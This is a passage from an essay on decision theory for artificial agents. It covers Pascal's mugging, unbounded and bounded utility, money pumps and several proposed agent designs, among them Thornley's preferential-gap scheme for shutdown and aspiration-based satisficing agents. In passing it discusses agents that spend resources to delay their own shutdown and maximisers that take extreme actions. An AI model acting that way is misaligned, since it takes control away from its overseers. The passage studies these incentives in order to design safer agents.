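Gaps don't protect an agent from muggers if every function in a finite set is unbounded. Suppose one function assigns x happy days a value of x and another assigns them √x. The agent compares one sure day with a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of a larger number. The gamble has the higher expected value under the first function once the prize is above 10¹⁶ days, and under the second once it is above 10³², so a mugger can offer 10³³ days and make the gamble better under both. For any finite set of unbounded functions, some prize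 is large enough to make the gamble better under all of them.

An infinite set of functions can behave differently. Suppose it contains x, √x, the cube root of x, and so on. Each function is unbounded, but no prize is large enough to make the gamble better on all of them, so the agent never prefers the gamble. Unfortunately, it also doesn't prefer a 99.9 per cent chance of any finite number of days to one sure day. Sufficiently high roots of any positive number are close to 1, so the set in effect includes a bounded function that counts only whether the agent gets any days at all.

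To resist the mugger using gaps, the agent therefore needs at least one utility function that ranks refusing above paying, which in practice means a bounded one. If Pascal has both a suitable bounded function and an unbounded one, there is a gap between paying and keeping his wallet, and he may do either. This matches Tarsney's view that such long shots are optional. But the agent's protection then comes from bounded utility. The gap also doesn't determine what the agent should do, so a designer would still have to specify how it chooses when its functions disagree.

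### Trading across a gap

The standard argument for completeness is a money pump. Someone who holds a ticket for a hike that comes with a sticker is offered the show in exchange. They have no preference between the two, so they may accept. They also have no preference between the show and the same hike without the sticker, so they may then trade the show for that hike. After two permissible trades, they have lost a sticker and gained nothing.

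This pump is weaker than the one the dean used on the academic with cyclic preferences. The academic preferred each new contract, whereas the hiker has no reason to trade and can decline. Gustafsson still considers preferences faulty if acting on them permits such a loss. He also holds that what an agent may rationally choose depends only on the options it still has. If so, having once had the sticker doesn't give the hiker a reason to refuse the second trade.

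Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent can follow a simple policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the hike with the sticker for the show, the hiker must keep the show when someone offers the plain hike. They lose nothing by their own standards, since they have no preference between the show and the plain hike. Lin and the agent in Kosonen's pump against discounting would have to act against a strong preference to avoid their losses by sticking to a plan, which the policy for gaps never requires.

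It makes the agent's choices depend on its history, contrary to Gustafsson's principle. Two agents with the same preferences and the same tickets may have to choose differently because one once held a better ticket. That seems reasonable if the alternative is a pointless loss. The agent also needs a reliable memory of what it has turned down, and as that record grows, fewer of the gaps in its preferences leave it free to choose either way.

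Some people have used money pumps to argue that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximise expected utility, because a capable system would avoid being exploited. Adam Bales argued in 2023 that this inference fails. If Thornley's policy works, incomplete preferences are one reason it fails, since a system could have them and still avoid every sure loss from money pumps.

### Two proposals for artificial agents

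Peter Eckersley argued in 2019 that designers should not give a powerful AI system a single, completely ordered objective. He drew on proofs in population ethics that no complete ranking of possible populations can satisfy certain sets of conditions that each look compelling. A system with a complete ranking would violate at least one of these conditions with full confidence. Eckersley suggested using partially ordered objectives, or making the system uncertain about which ordering is right, so that it would treat some choices as unsettled.

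Thornley's own proposal for shutdown is to train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until someone shuts the agent down. Between a shorter trajectory and a longer one, the agent would have a preferential gap, meaning that it would prefer neither, even if one of them were slightly improved. It could then work hard to do well in whatever time it had, with no reason to use resources to delay or hasten its shutdown.

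Neither of them tried to solve the problem of infinite or unlimited value, and preference gaps in these places don't solve it. If one of Thornley's agents knew when it would be shut down, and its utility for trajectories of that length had no upper limit, it would still pay a mugger who promised enough.

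## Agent designs built on rankings, events or targets

Eckersley and Thornley would leave gaps in an artificial agent's preferences. Other designers have tried to avoid a real-valued utility function over outcomes in different ways. June Ku's design uses only the order in which people rank outcomes. Abram Demski would assign values to events instead of complete outcomes, and a group led by Jobst Heitzig gives agents targets to meet instead of quantities to maximise. None of these designers set out mainly to deal with infinite values or tiny probabilities, and both problems can arise even without such a utility function.

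### Reading values from brains

Ku's design, MetaEthical.AI, is a program that specifies how an AI should find out what people value, without specifying what those values are. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019), Ku motivates the design with a view common among researchers who worry about advanced AI. On this view, human values are so complex that an AI that missed even one part of them could produce very bad outcomes, so specifying how to find them is more promising than listing them. Ku doesn't argue for this view in the paper.

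Ku assumes that the AI has unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it. For each brain, the AI looks for the decision algorithm that the brain implements. The algorithm must match the brain's causal processes and describe its behaviour compactly. The AI also prefers charitable interpretations, which present the person as coherent and rational.

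The AI then works out what each person would value on reflection. It simulates many ways the person's thinking could continue. It gives more weight to continuations that better satisfy the person's standards for deciding what to value, without introducing unrelated changes such as noise or bias. In the first version of the design, this gives each person an ordinal utility function, which is a ranking of outcomes from worst to best. A rule then combines these rankings into one for the AI to follow.

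The program is meant as a precise statement of an ideal, and nobody could run it on a real computer. Ku says one of the quantities it uses is uncomputable, though an approximation could replace it, and computing the rest would take an astronomical amount of time.

### The median outcome and the coin toss

A reader asked Ku how the AI would choose between the median outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. The combined ranking can't settle this. Suppose it puts a flourishing world above today's world, and today's world above extinction. Utilities of 10, 9 and 0 fit that ranking, but so do 10, 1 and 0. The AI should keep today's world under the first set of utilities and gamble between flourishing and extinction under the second. Ku acknowledged the problem and replied that the ordinal utility functions would have to cover prospects, not just outcomes.

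Another comment pointed out that the compromise between people depends on how the AI divides the world into outcomes. Suppose the AI chooses the ranking that disagrees with people's own rankings on the fewest pairs. One person ranks three outcomes A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each of those orders is an equally good compromise, with four disagreements. If the AI splits C into two versions that everyone regards as the same, the order B, C, A has six disagreements and the other two have seven, so the AI chooses B, C, A. Ku's first version takes the division into outcomes as given.

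A ranking of outcomes can handle infinitely good outcomes because the AI never adds or multiplies values. It can put eternal bliss at the top and rank longer lives above shorter ones without limit. It also avoids Pascal's mugging, because ranking a thousand quadrillion happy days above one day doesn't determine how to rank a tiny chance of them. But the design avoids these problems only because it gives no guidance about risk, and an AI acting in the real world is almost never certain what its actions will lead to.

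Some rules for choosing under risk rely only on the order of outcomes. Stochastic dominance is one, but it doesn't rank today's world against the coin toss. Another is to judge each prospect by its median result. An agent that followed the median rule would ignore the mugger, but it would also accept a 49 per cent risk of extinction for a 51 per cent chance of a slight improvement.

Ku proposed that the AI rank prospects instead. If the ranking satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, it is equivalent to a real-valued utility function, even if nobody writes down the numbers. A ranking that violates continuity brings back tiers of value, and one that violates completeness brings back gaps, which are pairs of prospects it doesn't compare.

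Combining people's rankings of prospects also brings back real-valued utilities. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) discusses Harsanyi's theorem in its usual form, which concerns people instead of theories of value. If everyone's preferences and the combined preferences satisfy the axioms, and the combined preferences rank one prospect above another whenever it is better for someone and worse for no one, the combined utility is again a sum of individual utilities. One person with unbounded utility can then make the AI reckless on everyone's behalf, even if everyone else's utility is bounded.

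Broome adds that these conditions usually conflict, because they can all hold only if everyone agrees about probabilities. How people rank outcomes also depends on their beliefs, so the conflict may remain even if the AI supplies the probabilities and takes only rankings of outcomes from people. Savage's example of an outcome was a refreshing swim with friends, but how much someone wants the swim depends on how likely they think they are to get cramp, and to drown if they do. Broome considers this a strong objection to any theory that takes the distinction between outcomes and prospects for granted, though complete possible worlds might count as genuine outcomes.

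### Reductive utility

Demski objects to starting from complete worlds. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), he describes a view he calls reductive utility, which he thinks many people hold implicitly. On this view, an agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe. Its utility function assigns each configuration a real number, which a program could compute to any desired precision.

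Few people value particles for their own sake. If an agent values beauty or consciousness, a reductive utility function has to detect them in a description of quarks or vibrating strings. If the agent discovers that its physics was wrong, it needs a new function, because the old one assigned utilities to worlds the agent no longer believes in.

Requiring that a program can compute utility also rules out some simple preferences. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. We can describe a world by an endless string of digits, with a 1 for each day the agent presses the button and a 0 for every other day. A program that reads the string can output 10 when it finds a 1. But on the string of endless zeros, it would have to output −10 after reading finitely many digits. If it did so after a thousand digits, it would also output −10 for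 a world where the agent first presses the button on day 1,001, which is the wrong answer. So no program can compute this utility function.

Reductive utility also excludes the St Petersburg paradox, as Demski notes, because a computable function on endless strings of binary digits must be bounded. To calculate utility to within one unit, the program reads finitely many digits of each string. Some fixed number of digits, N, must be enough for every string, because otherwise there would be a string on which the program never stopped reading. There are only 2^N ways to fill in N digits, so the program has at most 2^N different outputs, and utility can't be more than one unit above the largest. Someone who values extra years of life without limit must therefore reject reductive utility. De Blanc's computable utility functions could be unbounded because they assigned utilities to whole numbers,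 not endless strings.

### Values for events

Demski's alternative builds on a theory that Richard Jeffrey proposed and the mathematician Ethan Bolker put into axioms. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, an agent ranks events, which Jeffrey expressed as propositions. Each event has both a probability and a utility, which Jeffrey called its desirability. If an event A can happen in two mutually exclusive ways, A₁ and A₂, then

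P(A) = P(A₁) + P(A₂)

U(A) = (P(A₁) × U(A₁) + P(A₂) × U(A₂)) / P(A).

The utility of an event is therefore the average utility of its parts, weighted by how likely each part is if the event happens. Suppose the agent thinks that one swim in ten leads to cramp. If swimming without cramp has utility 10 and swimming with cramp has utility −20, then swimming has utility 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. The −20 is itself an average, which could come from a 2 per cent chance of drowning, with utility −1,000, and a 98 per cent chance of a sore leg, with utility 0.

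Bolker's axioms assume that every event divides further in this way, so the agent never reaches a complete outcome. It can start with a judgement about swimming instead of calculating the utility of a swim from the utilities of possible universes. Its judgements about cramp and drowning only have to be consistent with that judgement. Demski argues that tables and quarks then have equal standing, since the agent infers both from experience.

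The theory also handles the button. Suppose the agent assigns probability 1/4 to pressing it on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, 1/16 to day 3 and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing it. At the start, its expected utility is 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button falls to 1/3, and its expected utility falls to about −3.3. After two days, the figures are 1/5 and −6. The agent can calculate these numbers without evaluating any endless string. It presses the button immediately because doing so is worth 10.

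In Demski's preferred version, the agent doesn't need a utility function, only expectations that it keeps revising. He bases this on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to claims, including mathematical ones, so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit them without limit. He concedes that such an agent might still procrastinate for ever if delay had some real benefit. Each day, it could coherently but wrongly believe that it would eventually press the button.

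### The numbers that remain

Desirabilities in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory are ordinary real numbers, despite the title of Demski's post. As Broome explains, Bolker proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, there are two measures, P and V, such that the agent ranks each event A by the ratio V(A)/P(A). P is the agent's probability, and V is probability multiplied by utility, so the ratio is the event's utility.

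The axioms include completeness, transitivity and a form of continuity. An averaging axiom replaces independence: if A and B can't both happen and A is better than B, then "A or B" is worse than A and better than B. This excludes infinite utilities. If salvation had utility ∞ and a dollar had utility 1, the event of getting one or the other would also have utility ∞ as long as salvation had some positive probability. It would then be as good as salvation, but the axiom requires it to be worse.

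A final axiom, impartiality, concerns a test of whether two equally good events are equally probable. We combine each of them with the same third event, which must be better or worse than they are. If the two combinations are equally good, the two original events are equally probable. The axiom requires the test to give the same answer whichever third event we use.

The numbers are less definite than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, because different pairs of probabilities and utilities can represent the same preferences. Suppose the agent's utilities average 0 over everything that might happen and are always above −1. We can replace each utility U with U/(U + 1) and multiply the event's probability by U + 1 without changing the ranking of events, and the probabilities still add up to 1. But a one-in-10,000 chance of utility 99 becomes a one-in-100 chance of utility 0.99.

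Even if the original utilities had no upper limit, the new ones never reach 1. So the agent's preferences don't always determine whether it is pursuing an enormous prize with a tiny probability or a modest prize with a larger one. The ambiguity disappears if a designer has programmed the agent's probabilities directly. It also disappears if the agent's utilities have no upper or lower limit because, as Broome notes, its preferences then fix the probabilities.

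### Believing that the game is impossible

Most axioms for expected utility force utility to be bounded, but Richard Kennaway mentions the Jeffrey–Bolker system as an exception in *Utility need not be bounded*. Broome explains that other theories require the agent to rank every gamble anyone can describe, including ones that couldn't exist, such as a coin toss that determines tomorrow's weather. Given a list of ever better prizes, we can then attach them to a series of coin tosses to make a St Petersburg game. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, events keep the probabilities that the agent actually gives them, so nobody can construct the game just by describing it.

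The problem remains if the agent assigns any positive probability to G, the event that it really plays the game. As before, the game is better than every version that stops after a fixed number of tosses, so no real number can be the utility of G. An agent that satisfies the axioms must therefore assign G a probability of zero.

Hájek (2004), in *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey*, describes this as a joint constraint on probabilities and desirabilities. As the prizes grow, their probabilities must shrink fast enough to keep the expectation finite. He finds the constraint odd, because an agent's opinion about a series of coin tosses shouldn't depend on the prizes attached to them. An agent that knows the coin is fair should also match its beliefs to the known chances. It can doubt that the bank will pay the larger prizes, but no law of probability requires that doubt. Assigning a probability of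 zero also conflicts with a principle held by Jeffrey's teacher Rudolf Carnap, that only contradictions deserve probability zero.

The agent could treat the game as possible if it gave up the continuity axiom and let the game have an infinite value, but it would then face the difficulties of infinite numbers. If it keeps the axiom, it has no preferences about gambles it considers impossible. A comment on *You can't have both unbounded utility functions, and meaningful expected utility comparisons* presents this limitation as necessary for keeping utility unbounded, and as acceptable if only certain gambles matter in practice.

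Pascal's mugger offers a finite prize, so the axioms don't exclude him. They limit how much weight such offers can have in advance, but this gives little protection once he has made one. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 1 in 100ᵏ to meeting someone who promises 10ᵏ happy days, for each whole number k, and thinks that one in 10 quadrillion such promises is genuine. Before it meets anyone, all these possibilities together are worth far less than a second of happy life. If it then hears a promise of 1,000 quadrillion days, that promise has an expected value of 100 days. If the agent values its wallet at one day, it hands it over, even though every event it believes possible has a finite utility.

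Some agents can't satisfy the constraint. Scott Garrabrant, commenting on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, finds unbounded utility acceptable if extreme events are improbable enough. But a separate comment in the same discussion reaches a conclusion like de Blanc's, that probabilities based on simplicity, like those in Solomonoff induction, don't make extreme events improbable enough. A short program can pick a level of utility at random, as in a St Petersburg game, then search through possible outcomes until it finds one at least that good. If utility is computable and unbounded, the search always succeeds. Because the program is short, the agent must give it a substantial probability, and so must believe that a St Petersburg game is possible.

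### Objections to the event-based design

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, reviewed Demski's post and agreed that changes in an agent's picture of the world are a problem for utility functions. But she thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker theory offers at most a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms propositions and how observations change their desirabilities. She also argues that giving up utility functions is unnecessary. Her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps a utility function and changes how the agent takes expectations, though she acknowledges that it has its own drawbacks.

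Kosoy doubts that agents need uncomputable utility functions, and she gives an example in which assigning utilities to events doesn't make expected utility computable. A computer program is chosen at random at the beginning of time, and a button is pressed on day n if and only if the program halts after exactly n steps. The agent can calculate the probability of a press on any given day by running all the programs short enough to halt by then. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. The event "the button is never pressed" therefore has no computable probability either, so the agent can't compute its expected utility.

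Demski could reply that the agent needs only a reasonable estimate that it revises as programs halt, the kind logical induction provides. Kosoy remains unconvinced that logical induction solves the problem. Preferences like the one about the button can also leave an agent without a best plan. If pressing it on day n is worth 10 − 1/n and never pressing it is worth −10, then pressing a day later is always better, but never pressing is the worst option.

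An agent that uses desirabilities to choose its actions faces a further difficulty. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis that Broome discusses, you and your twin each decide whether to be nice or nasty. You get 5 if both of you are nice, 1 if both are nasty, 7 if only you are nasty and 0 if only your twin is. You think so alike that there is, say, a 90 per cent chance you will choose the same way. Being nice then has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and being nasty 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6.

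But your choice doesn't affect your twin's, and whatever your twin does, you get more by being nasty. Most people conclude that a selfish person should be nasty, so the theory seems to recommend the wrong act. Broome responds by treating it as a theory of how good events are rather than what to do. Learning that you were going to be nice would be good news for you. This response is less useful for designing an agent, which needs a rule for acting.

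### Targets instead of maxima

Heitzig and his colleagues would have an AI try to meet a target, which they call an aspiration, instead of giving it a ranking or a utility function. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig 2024) collects their work on such agents. They worry that any measure of success will leave out something people care about, and that a powerful agent maximising a flawed measure will take extreme actions. An agent with a modest target can usually meet it in many ways, so its designers can have it choose a safe one.

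The economist Herbert Simon introduced the related idea of satisficing, which means looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes a satisficer's target as a range of acceptable outcomes and notes that the satisficer's behaviour changes once it reaches that range; a maximiser has no such stopping point.

In the simplest version of the design, the agent tracks one quantity and tries to make its expected total equal a given number. For example, an agent that wants apples can walk to the market, take a bus that has a two-thirds chance of arriving before closing time, or stay at home. At the market it can buy three apples or six. It first works backwards from the end of the day to find the range of expected totals that each action allows:

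| Action | Lowest expected number of apples | Highest expected number of apples |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the target is an expected total of 3 apples. The agent can walk to the market and buy three, which meets the target with certainty. It can also take the bus, because the expected total for that option can be anywhere from 2 to 4. The target is halfway along that range, so if the bus arrives in time, the agent aims for the halfway point of the range at the market, 4.5, by tossing a coin to decide between three apples and six. Its expected total is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3, as required, but it is equally likely to come home with no apples, three or six.

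If the target is 1, no single action meets it, so the agent mixes one that falls short with one that overshoots. It tosses a coin to choose between staying at home, which gives 0, and taking the bus to try to buy three apples, which gives 2.

Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, in *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, prove that an agent of this kind meets its target whenever the target is feasible and the agent's model of the world is accurate. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* uses a different model of satisficing and finds that an agent whose aspiration is too high keeps exploring and never settles on an option.

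The guarantee alone doesn't make the agent moderate. It could also reach the apple target by tossing a coin between the most and the fewest apples it can get. Members of the group give the example of an agent that has to restore the Earth's average temperature. It could meet this target by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

### Several targets at once

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities, so the target is a region instead of a number. For example, someone might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any combination of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each on average. The region determines which trade-offs are acceptable, and the agent never combines the number of apples, the number of oranges and the cost into a single value.

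When there are two quantities, the agent starts from three reference policies whose expected totals form the corners of a triangle that overlaps the target region. It can reach any point in the triangle by mixing the three policies. At each step, it moves the target region and, if necessary, shrinks it to fit what the next action can achieve. It then randomises among a few actions so that the average result stays within the original region.

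The agent can use its remaining freedom to apply safety criteria, such as preferring actions that resemble a human's usual behaviour or avoiding states from which a malfunction could cause a lot of disorder. Dima and colleagues advise against fully optimising these criteria, since that would bring back the risks of maximisation. Instead, they would have the agent choose at random, with higher probabilities for actions that score better.

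Simple measures of moderation can also have odd effects. In another of the group's examples, an agent has a week to gather fourteen apples and can pick at most six a day. If it minimises one measure of how extreme its remaining target is, it picks six apples on each of the first two days. If it minimises a similar measure of how extreme each day's harvest is, it does nothing for four days and then has to pick the maximum at the end.

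An agent with an expected-value target violates the independence axiom, so it isn't maximising some other utility function. Suppose the target is an expected total of exactly 3 apples. Getting none for certain misses the target, and so does getting six. By independence, an even chance of none or six should then be worse than a sure three. But that gamble also has an expected total of 3, so it meets the target equally well.

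### When the target is an expected value

Dima and colleagues consider only bounded target regions and environments with finitely many states, each of which the agent visits at most once, so all the expected totals are finite. This depends on restricting the environment, and without that restriction the totals can diverge.

Suppose the market has a stall that gives away apples according to a St Petersburg game. Any positive probability of playing makes the expected number of apples infinite, so an agent with a target of "at least 3" could meet it by staying at home and playing with a probability of one in a trillion. A target with an upper limit, such as exactly 3, prevents this because the agent can meet it only by never playing. But if the agent assigns every action some chance of leading to a St Petersburg game, as an agent with Solomonoff's probabilities does, then every action has an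 infinite expected total and no finite target is feasible. If the payoffs are like those of the Pasadena game, the expected total is undefined, so there is no fact about whether the agent has met its target.

Tiny probabilities cause trouble even when all values are finite. A one-in-a-billion chance of three billion apples, and otherwise none, has an expected total of three, so the agent considers it as good as a bag with three apples in it. If the agent is short of its target, a mugger can raise its expected total to the target with a large enough promise, even one that is very unlikely to be kept. Once the agent expects to meet its target, larger promises don't tempt it, because it doesn't want more.

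An exact target can also make the agent give up certain benefits. Suppose it learns of a one-in-a-billion chance that a computer error will send it three billion apples whatever it does. Its expected total is already at the target of 3, so it has to stay at home and will almost certainly get nothing.

A rule against high variance would help, since the one-in-a-billion gamble has a variance of about nine billion and the bag of apples has none. Dima and colleagues suggest low variance as one criterion for choosing among actions, but the agent applies it only after using the target to determine which policies are allowed. The criterion also doesn't help when the error can happen whatever the agent does, because no policy then avoids the variance.

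### Targets for probabilities

A better solution within the same framework is to set targets for the probabilities of events. Dima and colleagues point out that a quantity can be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so that its expected total is the probability of the event. A designer could then ask for at least a 95 per cent chance of bringing home between three and six apples, and at most a 1 per cent chance of injuring someone.

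Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so no prize can make the expected total infinite or undefined. A one-in-a-billion chance of three billion apples no longer meets the target, and the possible computer error has little effect. The mugger's promise can't change any of the probabilities by more than the chance that he keeps it. Of the targets considered here, this is the only kind that handles both infinite values and small chances of huge payoffs without restricting what the agent may believe.

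However, the agent ignores differences that matter. If its target is at least a 95 per cent chance of rescuing a ship's crew, a plan with a 95 per cent chance is as acceptable as one with a 99.9 per cent chance. Unless the designer defines separate events, the agent also treats a crew of three the same as a crew of three thousand. Limits that apply to one task at a time also let small risks add up across tasks, as slack did for agents that rank values in tiers.
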